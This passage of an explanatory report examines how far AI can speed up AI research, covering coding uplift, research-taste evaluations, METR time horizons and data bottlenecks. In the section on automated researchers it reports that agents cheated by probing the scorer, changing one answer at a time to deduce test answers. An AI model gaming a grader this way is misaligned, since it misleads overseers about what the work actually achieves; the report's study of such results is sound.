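Eight times the code means far less than eight times the research, but still more than twice as much. At a factor of eight, this result depends surprisingly little on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work, because two effects almost cancel. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, a smaller speed-up in coding explains the same output.

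Kwa then adjusted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and settled on about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree, mostly about how useful the new code is. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's estimate of uplift to about 2. Much of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a program that draws a map of a project's tasks, and people may write more of it because coding with AI is fun. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that longer code and low-value code together could reduce the real increase to about 2.5 times. By the same formula, uplift would then be only about 1.6. Some of the code also goes into commercial products, where it may earn money without helping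 research.

Anthropic's later figure makes these objections more pressing. The table applies Kwa's equations to both increases.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Uplift if code output rises 8-fold | Uplift if code output rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The cancellation that made the first estimate stable no longer occurs. Redwood Research's exponents imply that research progress has doubled even at the lowest figure in the last column, which would require coding to be about 550 times faster. Anthropic doesn't think its progress has sped up that much. In November the company said it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Kwa describes as a doubling, but it based this on expectations about future models, not current ones.

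If Anthropic is right, either labour matters less to research than those exponents imply, or most of the extra code adds very little. As an easy test of whether AI-written code is wordier than human-written code, a reader of Kwa's note proposed having an AI delete every line it can from samples of both without changing what the programs do, then comparing how much is left.

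## Research judgement

If AI can write and run the code for any experiment, a company will soon have more ideas ready to test than chips to test them on. It then needs research taste, which is the ability to choose which ideas to test and to interpret the results. The argument that taste is the bottleneck capability depends on this shortage of compute for experiments.

Suppose a team has 50 ideas, five of which would work, and enough compute to test ten. If it picks at random, it will find one working idea on average. A team that picks twice as well will find two on average with the same compute. Faster coding wouldn't help either team, because compute limits how many ideas they can test. Skill at reading results also saves compute. A researcher who sees early that a run is failing can stop it, and one who recognises a lucky result won't build more experiments on it.

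Research taste includes judging which problems deserve months of work. It also includes experimental taste, which is the ability to judge which experiments to run on a given problem and what to conclude from them. The best measurements so far are of experimental taste.

### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and keep them secret, so that no model can have seen a solution. They published one other problem, which is not part of the test. It supplies about 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of raw web text in nine languages, and the researcher must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. Every language counts equally in the score, but the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, less than a quarter of an equal share of the 500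 million. The researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and which of the other pages are junk.

The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words to a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes all the experiment code, runs it on a single high-end chip and reports the result. AI monitors reject any description that leaves research decisions to the coding agent, and any report in which the agent gives research advice. Differences in score should therefore come from how the person or model chooses and interprets experiments. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 direct the research and write the code itself, it did about as well as when it directed a separate coding agent.

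The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours on the relevant literature beforehand, then worked without AI help on the research decisions. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn define a model's experimental taste by how much compute it saves against that baseline:

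compute multiplier = compute the best expert attempt needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the best expert attempt needed about 3 hours of chip time to match what o1 achieved in 40.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3. Claude Fable 5.1 had 1.7, GPT-6 Astra 1.6 and Opus 4.8 0.84. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

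The figure for Opus 5.5 is uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The model refused one of the eight problems, and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between problems. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score, although the doubling time is also uncertain, ranging from 1.7 to 5 months.

### What a twofold multiplier saves

If the best expert needs the full 40 hours to reach a certain score, a researcher with a multiplier of 2 reaches it in 20 and has 20 hours left to improve on it. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for the chip, those 20 hours are worth $50. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on experiment compute, the same multiplier would be worth $500 million a year if it held at that scale. But TasteVal allows only one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware.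 The researcher may not be able to finish in the same time on half the hardware, because the results of one experiment can't inform the design of others running alongside it.

Redwood Research's exponents give a rough estimate of the effect on AI progress. Doubling effective experiment compute would make research progress 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast, and AI progress as a whole about 1.24 times as fast. Multiplying effective experiment compute by 2.3 would make AI progress as a whole about 1.3 times as fast. A company would gain this much only if its own researchers choose experiments no better than the TasteVal experts did.

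A high multiplier can also come with only a slightly better final result. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. Scores on this scale have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be right because progress slows towards the end of an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours going from 0.95 to 1, a model that is only slightly better can reach 1 in half the time. Compute saved is more useful for forecasting the speed of research, but Opus 5.5 is not 2.3 times as good a researcher in any everyday sense.

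Fable 5.1 also didn't win by inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. Most of the stronger submissions combined known techniques. The experts didn't invent anything either, so 40-hour problems may not require invention. The experts did account for chance better than Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

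### Predicting which ideas will work

A researcher who could tell in advance that an idea would fail wouldn't need to test it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

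Twenty-five experts then judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). A lead of seven pairs is small, and picking the best expert on each topic with hindsight would have given 27 correct answers. The system also got 21 of 33 comparisons right on unpublished ideas, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The 77% figure comes from far more pairs, though Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the system picked up on superficial features of the descriptions. The experts' score may matter more than the system's, because if specialists do no better than chance on ideas in their own field, AI doesn't need much skill at prediction to match them.

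### Running a whole project

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces, a shared forum and a server that scored every attempt. The agents had to choose and run their own experiments, and they closed 97% of the gap between a weakly supervised model and a fully trained one. The models they trained were so small that a training run took less than two hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large number of easily produced ideas might make up for a lack of research taste.

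But people supplied some of the taste by giving each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and closed much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the two human researchers. Trying everything is also practical only when each try takes little time and compute, since a company can do hundreds of two-hour runs but not hundreds of three-month ones.

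The agents were very good at raising their scores, but that is only part of judging what is worth researching. Their best method, developed on chat data, closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding worse. On the full-size Claude Sonnet 4, the gain from one of the leading methods was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

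The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, had more freedom. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a test in which the team gave the system only the theme of a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The system proposed ideas, discarded those too close to existing papers, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The team submitted three papers for blind review. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted.

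The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising work at each stage. Lu and colleagues say the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others and at greater cost. That is true, but someone would still have needed taste to recognise the good one.

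### Choosing a direction

All this evidence comes from work with quick feedback. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per TasteVal attempt and could change course after each. A researcher whose ideas each need a three-month training run would take six years to get 24 results. Someone who is excellent at learning from quick results may not be especially good at learning from slow ones. Chan and colleagues also warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, although some extrapolation from very small runs is already possible.

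Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this worry by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. The multiplier fell by about half for Claude Opus 5.0 and by 60% for the older Opus 4.5. Neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts, who never tried the harder version, might have done worse on it too. The similar drops give no sign that AI is improving more slowly at problems without a clear score. However, the models could still build their own tests and get answers within hours.

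In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let models choose the question as well. Six models, including Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments at a time and ranked them. A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% opened a new direction. A model's top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking the experiment the model had listed first worked about as well as using its top choice. The models could clearly propose worthwhile experiments, but there is little evidence that they could identify the best ones. The study did not test people on the same task, so human researchers may be no better at ranking experiments.

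In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models searched the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The team then compared the proposals with human researchers' papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so these were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked.

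The proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers but much more rarely arrived at the same methods. This doesn't fit the simple story that AI can design experiments but can't choose directions. One explanation is that the models wrote the proposals without running anything, whereas the models in TasteVal could try something, fail and revise. Feedback may matter more than the size of the choice. The models that wrote the proposals also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. And picking a popular problem is easier than picking the one that will lead to good results.

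In early 2026 METR looked at how four leading AI companies used agents. Kanke notes that METR found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas. It isn't obvious that this holds the companies back much, because a company makes far fewer decisions about direction than about experiments. Setting direction becomes the bottleneck once results arrive faster than people can decide what they mean for the agenda.

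### Whether taste needs its own breakthrough

Taste might also develop along with general ability, as many other skills have, even if no one trains for it directly. In a 2025 discussion on his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that recent gains would carry over to scientific reasoning and intuition. A reader who thought a software intelligence explosion likely replied that companies could train for taste directly, by rewarding insights that improved a small model or by having models practise forecasting the results of training runs.

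The idea-prediction system is a working example of direct training. General ability also seems to matter, because the same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%. In TasteVal, newer models have become steadily better at predicting experimental scores and have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

The multiplier also rises with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one measure of general ability. It doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. If taste were only a by-product of general ability, a steadier relationship would be more likely. Companies may have begun training something that helps with research and that the index largely doesn't measure. That would be ordinary progress rather than a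 conceptual breakthrough. *IdeaTaste* gives less support to this view, because its older models matched more human ideas than its newer ones did, though the older and newer models came from different companies.

The AI Futures Model's results depend heavily on how fast taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's estimate of that rate with their own and kept his other estimates. The chance that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments, but TasteVal measures only experiment design.

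## Working unaided on long tasks

An AI agent with good research taste could still delay a project if it had to stop every few hours for a person to check its work. This is a reason to treat the ability to keep a project going for weeks or months without help as a separate bottleneck capability.

Suppose a project would take a person 160 hours, and an agent works ten times as fast. The agent goes wrong unless someone reviews its work after every portion that would take a person 8 hours. Each review takes 4 hours, mostly spent waiting for the reviewer to be free. The agent's own work takes 16 hours and the 19 reviews take 76, so the project takes 92 hours, which is only 1.7 times as fast as a person working alone. The table shows the same calculation for other agents.

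| Agent's working speed compared with a person's | Speed-up with a review every 8 human hours | Speed-up with a review every 40 human hours | Speed-up with no reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 100 times | 2.1 | 11.8 | 100 |

When reviews are frequent, making the agent reliable for a week instead of a day helps much more than making it ten times faster, which makes little difference.

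The weak point of this argument is that a researcher can run many agents at once. If each review needs only half an hour of the reviewer's attention, 19 reviews take 9.5 hours of it, and one person could oversee about 17 such projects in the time it would take to do one by hand. Reviews therefore limit a single project much more than they limit a company's total output. The argument is strongest for research where each result decides the next experiment.

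### How METR measures time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual measure of this ability, the time horizon. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people have never seen the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an estimate.

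An agent then attempts each task six times. A program grades the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the agent has a 33% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a 2-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. With a flatter curve, where k is 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only a tenth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the answer.

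The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs. An agent with a 40-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 40 hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Many small jobs also don't add up to a long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is fixing a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only by someone who remembers the earlier ones.

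### From two seconds to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then got faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Later fits to models released since 2024 give doubling times of roughly three to four months.

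| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

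METR has changed its tasks over time, so neighbouring rows are not strictly comparable. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

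This is fast even to people who expected fast progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast already looked much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

### When the trend reaches a month

A working month is about 167 hours, so a 40-hour horizon has to grow by a factor of 4.2, or about 2.1 doublings, to reach it. The table counts from November 20, 2026, and covers both curves described above for the 80% horizon.

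| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | At 80%, if that horizon is a quarter as long | At 80%, if it is a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| 5 months | September 2027 | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | April 2029 | January 2030 |

METR plots models by release date, and GPT-6 Astra was already available by October, so every date could be a month or more earlier. That shift is small compared with the other uncertainties. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the milestone by seven months to a year at the recent pace, or by 14 to 23 months at the older pace.

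A company might reasonably accept a 50% success rate if it can easily tell which attempts succeeded, since it could run several and keep one that worked. If checking a month of work takes a week, a 50% success rate is not much use.

### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard partly because small mistakes add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the project. Its chance of finishing n steps is 0.99 to the power n, which is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and almost zero for 1,000. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 69 steps. To double that horizon, it has to halve its error rate. If an hour of human work corresponds to ten steps, a month-long project takes 1,670 steps, and even a 50% chance of finishing it requires an error rate of about one in 2,400 steps.

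People make mistakes on long projects, but they finish because they notice and fix most of them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps if it can't correct its errors. If it catches and fixes nine in ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of finishing rises to 90%, the same improvement it would get from making a tenth as many mistakes.

This fits METR's 2025 observation that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to better reliability and adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

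But random slips don't explain all of GPT-5's failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on each attempt, all six attempts at a task would have gone the same way only about 3% of the time. So on many of the tasks it failed, GPT-5 lacked something specific that trying again did not supply, which could be a piece of knowledge, a debugging skill or the judgement to drop a bad plan. A longer horizon may therefore come from many separate improvements rather than from "stamina" as a single capability that a company could suddenly acquire.

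### Reliability in real research

Some of the best evidence on agents' reliability in 2026 comes from inside the AI companies. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

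Agents that can carry out long tasks may still fail many of them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November that show agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

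Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what agents can do at work. The ratios in the essay imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Starting from 12 minutes, a one-month horizon at 80% success is 9.7 doublings away. Agents would reach it in late 2029 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in mid-2032 if it doubles every seven. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

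The comparison has problems. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements. Critics also point out that some of the tasks people give agents at work may be impossible. If 15% are, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to score 80% overall, so a few impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability on long projects. This affects the 50% horizon less, and 46% success at two to four hours suggests that OpenAI's 50% horizon is below three hours, still far short of a working week.

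If both OpenAI figures describe the same sort of work, the agents' success falls from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks about 15 times as long. The gap between checking training runs and writing inference software is wider than that drop, so for OpenAI's researchers, the kind of task may matter more than its length.

### Tidy tasks

One reason for the gap is that METR's older tasks are unusually tidy. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic, and METR warns that most jobs are not like this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

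Companies also train models on work that a program can grade. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

In its November update, METR tried to cover some of that missing work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful evaluations is part of AI R&D, so this failure is more informative than most benchmark results, though one kind of assignment can't represent all research.

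Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

None of this refutes the trend. An agent's horizon could be much shorter on messy work than on tidy work and still double just as fast, in which case the milestone would still arrive, but later. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, from very different starting levels. But if growth depends on answers that a program can check, horizons on messy work could fall further behind every year.

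### Too few long tasks

Measurements of the best models are based on very little data. *How to game the METR plot* complains that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025", and adds that the task topics are public, so a company could train for them, even by accident. After METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of those had measured human times.

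As models solve nearly everything in a set, small choices in the analysis also start to matter. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and some fell by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

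An error of 2.3 times matters less to a forecast than it might seem. It is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace, and the March correction amounts to about five weeks. An error in the doubling time would be more serious. ErnestScribbler names one possible cause that the available data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which would distort the trend as well as the level.

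A further problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose as task length went from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had already passed the easy stretch by early 2025, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then. But nobody knows whether there is another easy stretch, or a hard one, between a week and a month.

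### How long is long enough

Even with perfect measurements, we would not know what horizon an AI needs to automate research. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, but in a steady exponential trend this removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent pace. An 80% horizon of 10 hours would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in March 2029 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in May 2031 if it doubles every seven.

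The more serious doubt is whether any particular task length marks a turning point. In METR's forecasting pilot, assuming that AI succeeded at month-long projects barely changed the experts' forecasts. The time saved by handing work back for review less often doesn't show a threshold either. Longer intervals between reviews make a project faster, but the gains shrink as reviews take up less of the total time. Once reviews take almost none of it, the project can get much faster only if the agent works faster or its experiments take less time to run.

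## Learning from little data and from experience

Models need far more examples than people to learn a new job, and they don't keep what they learn while doing it. An agent could finish a month-long project without help and still start the next one from scratch, whereas a person would remember which datasets were unreliable and which promising results had turned out to be noise. Some forecasters think these two limitations hold AI back most.

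Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner that needs 20 hours of practice is 1,000 times as sample-efficient as one that needs 20,000. Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining skills while working, without losing old ones.

Learning from little data and learning from experience both matter for research because its most valuable feedback is scarce. If a company does four very large training runs a year, a good researcher learns something lasting from each. A model that needs thousands of examples to improve its judgement can't learn much from four, however long it can work unaided. On this view, even with better coding and longer time horizons, AI would still depend on people whenever research moved into a new area.

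### Fixed weights and a finite context

A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Companies normally freeze the weights before releasing a model, so using it doesn't change them. Whatever the model learns during use has to fit in its context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Models learn quickly from examples in their context, but the context fills up, and its contents are gone when the session ends. A company could instead retrain the weights on each day's work, but that takes many examples and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills.

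In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that models' inability to learn from experience is a bottleneck. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, which could never be good enough. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs of corrections, but the next session started from nothing. Summaries helped only partly. A coding agent would undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

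Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* quantifies the gap in sample efficiency between people and AI models. A person takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had about 100,000 times as much text as a person. Counting a person's sights and sounds as another 100 billion tokens would shrink the gap to about 200-fold, but Patel points out that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with far less of this input.

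Bigger models need less data, but not nearly enough less. Under the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper, which relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data,

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and E, A and B are constants. If a company divides its compute between size and data in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. This is a strong argument that growth alone won't close the gap, though it can't rule out a better learning algorithm.

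### Patel's change of mind

In 2025 Patel estimated a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that companies would have no reason to spend so much on teaching models one program at a time if the models were about to learn for themselves. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more optimistic and expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026.

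By November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI had solved famous mathematics problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks AI research depends even more than mathematics on well-defined problems with checkable answers. If so, automated researchers could find a better learning algorithm without having one themselves.

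Patel still thinks the gap exists. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he no longer thinks someone must close the gap before AI research can speed up.

Two forecasters had made this point in replies to the 2025 essay. Kokotajlo expected automated coding to speed up research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would arrive years earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought something other than an inability to learn on the job held agents back at most useful tasks, and he expected fully automated AI R&D to come before human-level sample efficiency.

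Greenblatt roughly estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, about 3,300 times as many. He argued that a model that learned as much as a person from the same data and compute would therefore quickly become vastly superhuman. Sample efficiency may thus matter more than any other missing skill, even if it isn't the one holding up AI research today.

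### Whether money can buy the missing data

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, doubts that automated researchers could get that far so quickly. In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported his dispute with Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought.

Reed argues that AI R&D consists of many skills, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computer clusters, and that each takes real-world experience to learn. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Suppose every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work. Reed thinks it would take months to record enough, the first attempt at training on the recordings would fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use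 this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add several years.

Davidson expects companies to buy or make the data they need, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. AI can write more of the checkable coding and mathematics problems that models already train on. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, also works in virtual environments, where a model can practise far faster than in the real world.

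So far, spending money has not been a very quick way to get expertise. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the company's work on attacking models depends on a few expert attackers. Rushing the work produces "slop", though McIntyre thinks this could change.

A study by Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, partly supports each side. They compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without experts from other fields. The study covers only pre-training, so it can't show whether McIntyre's kind of data is just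 as easy to automate.

Reed (2026) raises a harder problem for Davidson in *The Goodhart Singularity*. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work instead of a record of people doing it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. Reed argues that better sample efficiency cannot help if no relevant data exists. Researchers in a data centre also couldn't tell which continual-learning algorithm was best without real problems to test it on.

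Davidson responds that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero program used the same algorithm to learn both games by playing itself. AI researchers could develop an algorithm on coding problems, then test it on accounting software and unfamiliar video games.

Sample efficiency also determines how quickly a shortage of data would end. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their work for four months, which would produce about 330 years of experience. A learner as efficient as a person would get several careers' worth of experience from these recordings, but one 10,000 times less efficient would learn only as much as a person does in about 12 days. Reed's objection is therefore strongest if AI still learns much as it does now when it starts to be used outside the data centre.

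Reed's essay is mostly about skills outside AI research, such as running a company or designing weapons. His case is weaker for AI R&D, because AI companies employ the experts, own the records and can test a fix on their own work. Davidson still accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI R&D if skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring badly. The two disagree more about what happens after AI R&D is automated.

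### If every stage takes 50% longer

In September, Davidson published a fuller version of the argument, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*. The paper distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of skills a model can learn from it.

Davidson doesn't think a shortage of data would stop a software intelligence explosion, because better algorithms get the same performance from less data and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. Data quality is more of a problem. Companies now improve it by paying experts for demonstrations or having models rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to make examples better than theirs, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one, which uses scarce compute.

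Reliance on broad coverage in training data causes what Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When AI invents a replacement, that material won't exist, and a model that learns slowly won't learn the new method well from a few AI-written papers. An AI that matched human researchers on old methods could fall behind them on its own inventions. One reader replied that good research taste also has to adapt as the field changes, so an intelligence explosion might be impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency.

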